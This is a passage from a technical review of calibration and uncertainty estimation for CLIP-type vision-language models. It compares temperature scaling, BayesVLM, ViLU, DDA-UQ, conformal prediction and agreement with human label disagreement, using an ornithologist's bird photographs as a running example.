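Other CLIP-type models are less well calibrated. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine open versions on three datasets. The seven vision transformers, trained on at least 400 million image–text pairs, had average ECEs between 0.03 and 0.07. The two ResNet-50s, trained on only 12 to 15 million pairs, had an ECE of about 0.27. This difference between models probably explains most of the disagreement between papers about whether CLIP is well calibrated.

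Levine and colleagues then fitted one extra temperature for each model on labelled ImageNet images and reused it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397. For one vision transformer, this lowered the average ECE from 0.063 to 0.022. Fitting the temperature on labelled images from each target dataset lowered it to 0.009, so the ImageNet temperature achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement without any target data. The best temperature for one of their models was about 1.55. Dividing the scores in the three-name example by this value lowers the top probability from 0.72 to 0.62.

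*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found the same with 35 models. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reduced the ECE on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. A temperature fitted on broad classes such as "bag" also improved calibration on narrow ones such as "backpack", though slightly less than one fitted on the narrow classes.

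A single temperature doesn't suit every kind of model. SigLIP was trained to score each image–text pair separately instead of choosing among texts. In a small test on photographs of everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that SigLIP remained poorly calibrated at a temperature that worked for two other CLIP-type models.

### Adapting the model can spoil its calibration

Users often adapt CLIP to a new dataset to make it more accurate, but this tends to make it overconfident. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to the unlabelled images it is classifying, for instance by changing the texts that represent the classes. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, five such methods raised average accuracy on the 11 datasets from 64.0% to between 65.4% and 70.9%. They also raised average ECE from 0.043 to between 0.075 and 0.243.

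Much of the harm occurs on images where the model's answer stays the same. One method, TPT, left CLIP's answer unchanged on 83% of the images in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. CLIP's accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, but its average confidence rose by 12.9 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues correct this by comparing the entropy of each adapted prediction with that of CLIP's original one. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, they raise the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its original level. The correction needs no labels and lowered the average ECE to between 0.038 and 0.074. But it can also undo a useful change. A method called DPE had fixed CLIP's underconfidence on Caltech101, lowering the ECE from 0.051 to 0.017, and the correction raised it to 0.054.

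Labelled images can do similar damage if they cover only some of the classes. CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, uses labelled images to learn a better text for describing the classes. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on classes left out of the tuning, in 11 datasets. Average ECE rose from 0.044 for the original model to 0.125, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3%. An ornithologist who tunes CLIP on the 100 species that have labelled photographs could therefore make it less accurate and less well calibrated on the other 100.

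### BayesVLM

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes BayesVLM, a method that estimates the uncertainty in CLIP's embeddings without using any images from the target dataset. Each of CLIP's encoders ends with a matrix that maps its features into the space shared by images and texts. Training produces one value for each entry of the matrix, but slightly different values might have fitted the training data almost as well.

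BayesVLM therefore replaces each matrix with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is narrower where a small change would increase the training loss more. Baumann and colleagues estimated these widths from 327,000 image–text pairs and chose one further setting using ImageNet.

The embedding of a photograph then has a mean μ and a variance σ² in each dimension, and the embedding of a text has a mean ν and a variance ρ². The expected similarity is approximately

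E[s] ≈ Σ μ_i ν_i / (√Σ(μ_i² + σ_i²) · √Σ(ν_i² + ρ_i²))

Larger variances increase the denominator, which moves the similarities towards zero and closer together. If the photograph's variance adds 21% to the squared length of its embedding and the texts have no variance, the similarities in the three-name example are divided by 1.1, and the top probability falls from 0.72 to 0.70. BayesVLM also accounts for the variance of the similarities, which lowers the confidence further.

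The table compares its ECE with that of the unmodified model and that of the model with a temperature fitted on ImageNet. None of the three used images from these datasets.

| Dataset | Unmodified model | ImageNet temperature | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| Food-101 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
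| ImageNet-R | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.087 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

BayesVLM has the lowest ECE on nearly every dataset, averaging 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the ImageNet temperature. But the negative log-likelihood, which is sensitive to ranking while the ECE is not, is almost the same for both. The temperature, which is much simpler, may therefore be about as useful.

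BayesVLM also works for models whose training data are not public. When Baumann and colleagues estimated the widths from a different collection of captioned images, the average ECE was again 0.023, although the ECE on SUN397 rose from 0.021 to 0.039.

### ViLU, a head that reads the class names

MCM can be confidently wrong about similar classes. Lafon and colleagues give the example of an American Eskimo dog that CLIP confidently calls a Siberian husky. A head that sees only the image can't solve this problem, because whether the answer is right also depends on which names are on the list. Their method, ViLU, gives the head three inputs:

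- the embedding z of the image
- the embedding of the name that CLIP chose
- a summary of all the names on the list, weighted by their relevance to the image

The summary comes from cross-attention, a standard component of transformers. It gives each name's embedding t_j a weight α_j and adds up the results:

α_j = softmax((W_Q z) · (W_K t_j) / √d)

summary = Σ α_j W_V t_j

Here d is the number of entries in an embedding, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices that ViLU learns. For a photograph of a warbler, the weights could be large for the names of similar warblers and close to zero for "mallard". The formula works for a list of any length, so a trained head can accept new names.

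A small network turns the three inputs into a number ŷ between 0 and 1. Unlike a loss-predicting head, it learns only whether CLIP's answer is wrong. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one, the training loss for each image is

loss = −[w · y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)]

The weight w is log(1 + number right / number wrong) in the current batch. If CLIP gets 80 images right and 20 wrong, w is log 5 = 1.61, so each error counts more than each correct answer.

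Lafon and colleagues removed parts of ViLU to see which ones mattered. The table gives the AUROC after training and testing on the same dataset.

| Inputs to the head | ImageNet | CC12M (web captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Image and chosen name | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| All three | 0.895 | 0.952 |
| MCM, for comparison | 0.808 | 0.888 |

On ImageNet, where the list is always the same, nearly all the improvement comes from the chosen name. The summary of the list matters much more on CC12M, where each batch has different captions. Learning to recognize errors also worked better than learning to predict a loss, raising the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.848 to 0.886 before the weighting was added.

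### Trained on the target dataset or moved to it

Lafon and colleagues mainly report the FPR95. One way to compute it is to set the threshold so that the estimate flags 95% of the errors, then measure the share of correct answers it also flags. Some papers instead keep 95% of the correct answers and measure the share of errors also kept. Either way, lower is better and a random estimate gives about 95%.

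FPR95 is a demanding measure. Suppose CLIP misidentifies 2,000 of the ornithologist's 10,000 photographs. A specialist who wants to catch 1,900 of those errors also has to check 5,600 correct answers if the FPR95 is 70%, but only 2,400 if it is 30%.

In ViLU's main result, its average FPR95 on 13 datasets was 40.7 percentage points lower than MCM's, and it ranked first on every dataset. But Lafon and colleagues trained a separate head on each dataset's labelled training images for this test, so the result shows how well ViLU can learn CLIP's errors on a known set of classes.

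In a second test, they trained one head on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. The advantage almost disappeared when they applied this head to 12 datasets without further training.

| Dataset | MCM | ViLU, pretrained on CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Caltech101 | 68.7% | 48.8% |
| Oxford Flowers | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 59.9% | 58.1% |
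| Food-101 | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| Aircraft models | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| EuroSAT | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Describable Textures | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| SUN397 | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 73.4% | 84.1% |
| UCF101 | 68.9% | 63.8% |
| **Average** | **70.5%** | **68.6%** |

The paper says that ViLU outperforms MCM on all 12 datasets, but its table shows ViLU performing worse than MCM on CIFAR-10, Food-101, Describable Textures and Stanford Cars. Most of ViLU's average gain comes from Caltech101. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.7% for MCM and 70.3% for ViLU.

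The transferred head also had MCM's score as an input, which the original design doesn't include. The head could have matched MCM by copying that score, so the test measures how much ViLU adds to MCM. On most new datasets, it added little.

A head that sees only the image did much worse, with an average FPR95 of 89.1%. Lafon and colleagues take this as evidence that an uncertainty estimate needs the class names. That is plausible, but ViLU also had MCM's score, which the image-only head lacked. Giving both heads the score would make the comparison fairer. The image-only result is also less bad than it looks. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an FPR95 of 89.1% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61. That is not far below the ImageNet-21k head's average of 0.65 on a different set of new datasets.

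Lafon and colleagues then asked whether the pretraining data had covered too few of the target concepts. They pooled the training images of all 12 target datasets, gave each image a caption containing its class name, and trained one head on the mixture. The average FPR95 fell to 63.1%. The head had learned from labelled images of every target dataset, although they describe the result as zero-shot. The head was still worse than MCM on five of the datasets, including Oxford Pets, where its FPR95 was 72.1%.

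The pooled head did surprisingly worse than the separate heads, by a wide margin, even though both had labelled images from the target datasets. The reason may be that its training lists, drawn from 12 datasets, mix cat breeds with textures and aircraft, so the head is trained less on telling one breed from another. If so, a pretrained head would need training lists of similar names as well as the right concepts.

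The next table lists these averages in order of FPR95. The rows marked with an asterisk cover ImageNet as well as the 12 datasets above, but MCM's average is almost the same with or without ImageNet.

| Method | Data from the target datasets | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only head, pretrained on CC12M | None | 89.1% |
| MCM | Class names | 70.5% |
| ViLU, pretrained on CC12M | Class names | 68.6% |
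| BayesVLM* | Class names | 65.1% |
| ViLU, pooled training | Labelled images | 63.1% |
| Image-only head, trained on each dataset* | Labelled images | 57.4% |
| ViLU, trained on each dataset* | Labelled images | 29.9% |

BayesVLM did better than the pretrained ViLU, although the paper never compares the two directly. But it is uncertain whether BayesVLM really ranks errors better than MCM. Lin and colleagues tested both on five datasets with the same type of CLIP model and found BayesVLM slightly worse on all five. The results differ most on EuroSAT, where Lafon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.743 for BayesVLM and Lin and colleagues report 0.615. Neither paper explains the difference. MCM is therefore still a reasonable choice for someone with no target images.

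### Learning what each class looks like

Lin and colleagues use labelled images in a simpler way. They compress CLIP's image embeddings to 128 numbers and fit a normal distribution to each class. When CLIP names a new photograph, they compute how well it fits the distribution of the chosen class compared with the other classes, which gives a visual score v between 0 and 1. The uncertainty combines this with CLIP's own top probability:

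u(x) = 1 − (max p_j + v) / 2

If CLIP gives "willow warbler" a probability of 0.72 but the photograph looks unlike the labelled willow warblers and v is only 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.54.

| Dataset | Top probability (AUROC) | With class distributions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.875 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.863 | 0.976 |
| Food-101 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| EuroSAT | 0.633 | 0.964 |
| Describable Textures | 0.770 | 0.911 |

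These results are for the smallest of the three models in the paper. For the other two, several baseline scores are identical on three datasets, which is probably a copying error.

Lin and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't change any network's weights, but it still needs labelled images of each class. In this test, those images came from the target dataset's own training set. With them, the method comes close to ViLU, for which Lafon and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.895 on ImageNet, 0.987 on Oxford Flowers and 0.948 on Food-101, using heads trained on each dataset.

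The largest improvement is on EuroSAT, where CLIP misclassifies most images. The labelled satellite images show what each type of land looks like, so the method can detect when CLIP's predicted class is wrong. Someone with those labels could also use them to correct the predictions, which might be more useful than knowing which ones to distrust.

### New images with the same names

Several papers also test a smaller change, in which the class names stay the same but the images look different. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on ImageNet and tested it on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, where it did better than MCM, with an FPR95 of 54.8% compared with 71.7%. On sketches of the same classes, ViLU did slightly worse than MCM, at 73.1% compared with 70.9%.

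*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that ViLU's advantage also disappeared on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and nearly disappeared on corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C). The paper's own method, DDA-UQ, held up much better. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test images | MCM | BayesVLM | ViLU | DDA-UQ |
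|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.783 | 0.835 | 0.782 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.721 | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.863 |

DDA-UQ models the image embeddings as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class. It measures how typical an image is of the whole mixture and how evenly its probability is spread across the classes. A small network, trained on labelled ImageNet images, uses these two measures and the image's embedding to predict whether CLIP is wrong.

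When DDA-UQ is applied to new images, its network stays fixed, but it keeps updating its distributions with the unlabelled test images. Unlike MCM, BayesVLM and ViLU, it has therefore learned something about the target dataset. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this by combining ViLU with DOTA, a method that also adapts to the test images. This raised ViLU's AUROC to 0.841 on ImageNet-R and 0.805 on ImageNet-C, closing roughly half of the original gap to DDA-UQ. Much of DDA-UQ's advantage may therefore come from access to the test images.

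The exact figures may be unreliable, because two other methods in the same table have identical scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, which is very unlikely without a copying error.

DDA-UQ uses unlabelled images, and the ornithologist has 10,000 of them. But the method learned its distributions from labelled images of ImageNet's classes, and it would need new distributions for 200 bird species. The paper's only possible test of new classes is on CIFAR-100, and Zhou and colleagues probably trained ViLU on CIFAR-100 itself. Their text suggests that the learned methods were trained only on CIFAR-10, but ViLU's AUROC of 0.910 on CIFAR-100 would then be remarkably high. It is almost the same as the 0.915 that Lafon and colleagues got by training ViLU on CIFAR-100.

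## How much a few labelled images from the new dataset help

An ornithologist who can label a few hundred photographs doesn't have to rely on zero-shot transfer. Ordinary training on about two labelled images per class has matched the best zero-shot results of 2023 at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. About 50 images can be enough to correct a vision-language model's confidence, but this correction hardly improves the ranking. Labelling only some of the classes can also make the estimates for the others worse.

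### Two images per class

After their zero-shot comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues ran a small test of light fine-tuning. They further trained the three best methods on each network, plus the plain classifier, on 1, 2, 5 or 10 labelled images of each test class. They tested them on other images of the same classes, treated birds, cars and products separately, and averaged the R-AUROCs.

The plain classifier matched the best zero-shot methods at around two labelled images per class according to the paper's text, or at two to five according to its figure caption. The counts may differ because the caption rounds the best zero-shot average, 0.569, up to 0.6, which takes more images to reach. The caption's range is probably the better guide now, because the head pretrained on ImageNet-21k later averaged 0.608 on the same collections without target labels, though with a different encoder.

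Class entropy probably recovered so quickly because fine-tuning gave the model the right list of classes. Labelling two images per class means labelling 200 photographs of birds and 196 of cars, but 22,636 of products.

The methods designed for uncertainty gained less reliably. Most improved, but some did not, and the results were very noisy. Kirchhof and colleagues call the experiment an initial attempt because they reused the settings from pretraining and didn't try training methods made for small samples. A learning rate chosen for 1.2 million images may well be wrong for 200. The test is therefore poor evidence that pretrained uncertainty is useless as a starting point, though it is reasonable evidence that plain training catches up quickly, since better settings would probably speed that up further.

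### A stronger baseline takes more labels

Lafon and colleagues compared ViLU, the head that uses CLIP's class names, with a much stronger baseline, MCM, which is CLIP's own top probability. They trained ViLU on growing shares of the labelled data. On ImageNet, it needed 2.5% of the training images (about 30,000, or 30 per class) to achieve a better FPR95 than MCM. At that rate, 200 bird species would take 6,000 labelled photographs, more than half of the ornithologist's collection. A smaller share was enough on EuroSAT's satellite images, where MCM is weak.

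Someone with that many labels could also use them to correct CLIP's answers. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, trained new classifiers on CLIP's embeddings with an average of 8 or 16 labelled images per class, and accuracy across 11 datasets reached about 80%. An unadapted CLIP model in the earlier tests of test-time adaptation averaged 64.0% on ImageNet and ten other datasets. An ornithologist would probably gain more from removing this many errors than from ranking them better.

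### What temperature scaling can repair

The simplest way to use a small labelled sample is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant T. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the labelled images. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

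With only one number to fit, the method needs very little data. Tu and colleagues found that the calibration error of vision-language models stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images, even on ImageNet, where a sample that small contains no images from most of the thousand classes. Vector scaling, which has separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of such corrections, notes that calibration sets are typically small, so researchers restrict themselves to simple kinds of correction.

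A temperature fitted on ImageNet already worked well for CLIP on other datasets. Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model was about the same across datasets and wordings of the class names. This doesn't hold for every classifier. Tu and colleagues ran tests that included sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of vision-language models to 0.05 but raised that of ImageNet classifiers to 0.15.

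Temperature scaling applies one constant, T, to every image. If a model is overconfident about warblers and underconfident about ducks, any change in T that helps one group hurts the other. The usual fitting procedure also treats each label as the only right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this leaves a calibration gap when people disagree about the label, although the gap was about thirty times smaller for images than for text.

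The method barely improves the ranking of errors. Across the 13 datasets used by Lafon and colleagues, it raised MCM's average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.820. The largest gain was on Caltech101, from 0.881 to 0.904, while on EuroSAT the AUROC fell from 0.641 to 0.630.

A small example shows how the order can change. In photograph A, the top species scores 1.5 points above one other species and far above the rest. In photograph B, the top species scores 4 points above each of nine other species.

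| Temperature | Top probability, A | Top probability, B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T = 2 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident about B, and at T = 2 it is more confident about A.

Recalibration doesn't make up for a poor choice of model either. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* found that the models with higher uncertainty before temperature scaling or label smoothing generally still had higher uncertainty afterwards.

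### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, coverage is the chosen probability that a set of labels contains the right one. The method needs a score that is high when a label fits an image badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that label.

1. Choose an error rate α, for example 0.2 for a coverage of 80%.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of N labelled calibration images.
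3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the ornithologist labels nine photographs, and a good model's scores for the correct species are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 0.2, the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score (10 · 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The set for a new photograph therefore includes every species with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A poor model's scores on the same photographs are 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. Its cut-off is 0.95, so its set includes every species with a probability of at least 0.05.

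| Species | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Willow warbler | 0.55 (in the set) | 0.30 (in the set) |
| Chiffchaff | 0.35 (in the set) | 0.25 (in the set) |
| Wood warbler | 0.06 | 0.20 (in the set) |
| Garden warbler | 0.02 | 0.15 (in the set) |
| Blackcap | 0.01 | 0.07 (in the set) |
| Goldfinch | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Both models have 80% coverage. If the new photograph is like the nine labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, and eight of those places are at or below the cut-off. The good model reaches this coverage with two species in its set, and the poor model with five. Random numbers used as scores would also give 80% coverage, but with 200 species, a set would contain about 160 of them, whatever the photograph showed.

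Real classifiers behave the same way. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) compared classifiers at a target coverage of 80%. A ResNet-18 with 69.9% accuracy and a large vision transformer with 88.5% both reached about 80% coverage, with average set sizes of 1.50 and 0.85. The second average is below 1 because some sets were empty. The choice of score affected set size even more. A ResNet-50's sets averaged 0.98 classes with the score used above and 10.88 with APS, which adds up probabilities from the most likely class down to the label in question.

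High coverage is therefore no evidence of a good uncertainty estimate. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a case where the prediction sets reached the intended 80% coverage but contained 5.6 classes on average, too many to narrow down the answer much.

Recalibrating the probabilities before building prediction sets can make the sets much larger. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. For a small version of DINO, an encoder trained without labels, the average set on ImageNet grew from 3.3 classes to 135 with one of the scores. Binning probably gave many classes the same probability, so they could no longer be ranked.

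### Spending labels on the classifier or on the cut-off

A user with a fixed number of labels has to decide how to use them. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu compared the options for CLIP, with an average of 16 labelled images per class and a target of 90%.

| Use of the labelled images | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| All for the cut-off, with CLIP unchanged | 90.1% | 4.8 |
| All for the cut-off, with CLIP adapted to unlabelled images | 90.6% | 3.6 to 3.9 |
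| Half to train a new classifier, half for the cut-off | 90.7% | 2.2 |

The labels helped more when used in the classifier. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) presents one of the two methods in the middle row. The method reduces the mismatch between CLIP's training data and the new task without setting aside more labelled images, and it made prediction sets up to 20% smaller across 15 datasets.

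The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so any one user may get lower coverage. If the scores have no ties, the coverage has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/(N + 2)), where c is the average coverage. The standard deviation is 12 percentage points with the nine photographs of the example, and about 3 points with 100 photographs and a target of 90%. Splitting the labels makes the cut-off less stable. With an average of four labelled images per class, the split method's coverage varied by about 4.5 points in either direction.

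Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the classifier for every candidate label of every new image. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu estimate that this would take about 500 seconds per image on ImageNet with ordinary training. They cut it to 0.03 seconds by discarding unlikely classes with CLIP, then updating a simpler classifier instead of refitting it. With this classifier shortcut, the formal guarantee no longer strictly applies, but coverage in their tests stayed close to the target.

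### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Photographs drawn at random from one collection meet this requirement, but calibration photographs from spring and test photographs from autumn generally do not.

Standard conformal prediction can fail when only the mixture of images changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested it in 100 environments that combined 26 kinds of images in different proportions, and it missed its 95% target in a significant number of them.

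Few-label experiments can break exchangeability in two less obvious ways. They usually take the same number of images from each class, but a real collection may have 500 robins and three ospreys. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu therefore kept each dataset's natural proportions in their calibration sets. Researchers also often train on the same few images they would use to set the cut-off. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes the model's scores on those images no longer comparable with its scores on new ones, and that coverage gets worse.

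Even with exchangeable images, 90% coverage overall could mean 95% for common species and 40% for rare ones. A separate cut-off for each species would fix this, but a 90% target then requires at least nine labelled images per species, or 1,800 for 200 species. With fewer than nine, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) faced this problem with plant photographs and kept only the 688 species that had at least 20 calibration images.

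### Species left out of the fine-tuning

Tuning on labels for half of the species can harm the uncertainty estimates for the other half. The earlier tests of CoOp showed this on classes left out of the tuning, and *M-PFT* (2026) reports almost the same result. It also reports a smaller rise in ECE, from 0.044 to 0.090, for ProDA, another prompt-tuning method.

A temperature fitted on the labelled species would probably make this worse. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, prompt tuning leaves CLIP underconfident about the classes in the tuning data and overconfident about the others. Suppose the tuned model is 70% confident and 80% accurate on the labelled species, but 80% confident and 65% accurate on the rest. The fitted temperature would be below 1, so it would raise the model's confidence on the rest even further above its accuracy.

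Several methods try to prevent the damage. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found that calibration error is associated with how far fine-tuning moved the raw scores, and uses that distance to correct confidence on both trained and unseen classes. *M-PFT* trains the class descriptions to stay distinct. With this correction, CoOp's ECE on new classes was 0.050 and 0.047 for two smaller CLIP models, roughly the same as the main model's before tuning.

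Calibration also depends on which part of the model the user trains. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studied federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their images. Updating the encoders' internal layers gave better-calibrated models than tuning the prompts. An ornithologist working alone might see a smaller difference, because prompt tuning produced worse-calibrated models in the federated setting than in ordinary training.

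### The choice of calibration images

Fitting a temperature requires only a rough match between the calibration images and the new task, but a method that learns which answers are wrong can require a much closer one. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that find the object a phrase describes, such as "the cup on the left". Their method estimates the chance of a correct answer from the model's record on labelled examples with similar phrases and images, giving the closest ones the most weight. It does not use the model's own confidence.

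The table compares several sources of labelled examples for a model called Molmo. It gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher scores mean better separation of right and wrong answers.

| Source of labelled examples | Tested on RefCOCO (everyday photographs) | Tested on RoboRefIt (robot scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 44.4 |
| RefCOCO | 80.9 | 53.2 |
| RoboRefIt | 69.3 | 66.6 |
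| VG3000 (varied public photographs) | 74.8 | 58.8 |

Examples from the same source as the test gave the largest improvement in both columns. Robot scenes didn't help on everyday photographs. They did almost no harm, because the method falls back on the model's answer when it finds no similar examples. The varied public photographs gave about half of the possible gain on RefCOCO and about two thirds on RoboRefIt.

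About 1,000 images were enough for a useful estimate. With more images, the ranking kept improving, but calibration improved only slowly. Zhang and colleagues also found that isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases, turned the estimates into probabilities better than temperature scaling, which was less stable at intermediate confidence. That advantage might disappear with 50 images, because fitting a flexible curve takes more data than fitting a single temperature.

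### Working without labels

Some users cannot label images for the new task. The park's rarest birds may appear in only one or two photographs, and a shop's catalogue may change faster than anyone can label it. Developers who publish an encoder can't collect labels for every use other people will find for it.

If the user knows the class names, artificial images can replace real ones for calibration. Tu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to describe each class and the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce one picture per class from the descriptions. A temperature fitted on these pictures lowered the average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07 across four sets of classes, though it was still 0.12 for the set of living things. The generator also has to depict each class accurately, which is least likely for the rare species that lack photographs.

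Some methods for frozen networks also need no target labels. The method of Bergna and colleagues passes the original training images through the network once and stores the network's internal values, compressed into cluster centres. For a new image, each unit's variance is small if its layer's values are close to the stored ones and grows with distance from them. The user therefore needs access to suitable training images, which developers don't always publish. A variance that measures distance from ImageNet could also rank the bird photographs as poorly as an out-of-distribution detector does. The paper reports improvements in calibration and out-of-distribution detection, but these results don't show whether the variance has this problem.

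Even when labels are easy to get, a small sample cannot replace zero-shot benchmarks. Suppose the ornithologist labels 400 photographs to test a pretrained estimate, and the model gets 80 of them wrong. The AUROC of an estimate no better than chance would have a standard error of about 0.04, by the earlier formula. The sample could show that an estimate scoring 0.65 is useful, but it could hardly show whether a method scoring 0.61 is better than one scoring 0.57. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 5,200 labelled photographs, which would be enough to train a new classifier instead.

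## Checks against human disagreement and degraded images

The ornithologist can also check an uncertainty estimate without counting the model's errors. One way is to ask several people to name each bird and see whether the estimate is higher where they disagree. Another is to blur a sharp photograph and see whether the estimate rises. Pretrained estimates tend to pass both checks on ordinary photographs. But people and models often have trouble with different images, and neither check shows which kind of uncertainty an estimate measures.

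### Measuring disagreement between people

Suppose 50 people name the bird in a photograph. The entropy of their votes measures how much they disagree, and it is computed the same way as the entropy of a model's class probabilities. If all 50 say "chiffchaff", the entropy is 0. If 45 say "chiffchaff" and 5 say "willow warbler", it is 0.33, and an even split between the two gives 0.69. Some papers divide by the logarithm of the number of classes so that the maximum is 1, which doesn't change how the images rank.

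CIFAR-10H is one of the few datasets with dozens of human labels per image. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), it contains more than 511,000 human judgments, 47 to 63 for each image.

Kirchhof and colleagues used CIFAR-10H and four smaller collections, which show plants, seabed animals, pigs and turkeys. For each of their ImageNet-trained models, they computed the rank correlation between the model's uncertainties and the entropy of the human labels. Models with a higher correlation also tended to have a higher R-AUROC, and the rank correlation between these two scores was 0.80. This supports using the R-AUROC, which needs only one label per image.

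The 0.80 figure compares models with each other, so it doesn't mean any of them agrees closely with people. For example, three models' uncertainties could correlate with human entropy at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, with R-AUROCs of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. The rank correlation between the two scores would be 1, even though all three models agree poorly with people.

The pretrained uncertainty head also gives higher values to images that people find ambiguous. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues used a relabelled version of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, in which annotators could give an image several labels or none. The head separated ambiguous images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.701. ImageNet-21k includes all the classes in this test, so the result is little evidence about unfamiliar classes. An image may also get several labels because it shows several things, such as a desk with a keyboard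 and a monitor, rather than because it is hard to recognize.

But the same head ranked errors only slightly better than chance on the plant collection, Treeversity, which contains naturally ambiguous images. The head may detect ambiguity much better in everyday scenes than in specialized subjects.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on the relabelled ImageNet images, all trained on ImageNet itself. They included loss prediction, the basis of the pretrained head. Nearly all had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels, so the choice of method made little difference. Even a perfect estimate would score below 1, because many images have exactly the same label entropy.

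### People and models have trouble with different images

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of face images with expression labels from up to ten people per image. The rank correlation between the entropy of a single network's predictions and the entropy of the human labels was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+.

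They emphasize that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks chose the same class while the annotators were divided. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single dissenting vote out of about 51 counts as a division. If every annotator accidentally picked a wrong class 2% of the time, about 64% of the images would have at least one dissenting vote, which matches the share in the dataset. On the 5,044 images where the networks agreed and the annotators were divided, the networks' answer was wrong only 8 times.

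On FER+, Singh and Pakrashi also report how often most of the networks were wrong about the images that divided people.

| Images that divided people | Number | Most networks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All eight networks agreed | 1,195 | 103 (9%) |
| The networks disagreed | 1,376 | 497 (36%) |

Disagreement between the networks was therefore a useful sign of error even when all the images were ambiguous to people. An estimate that correlates only moderately with human disagreement can still help a specialist find the model's mistakes.

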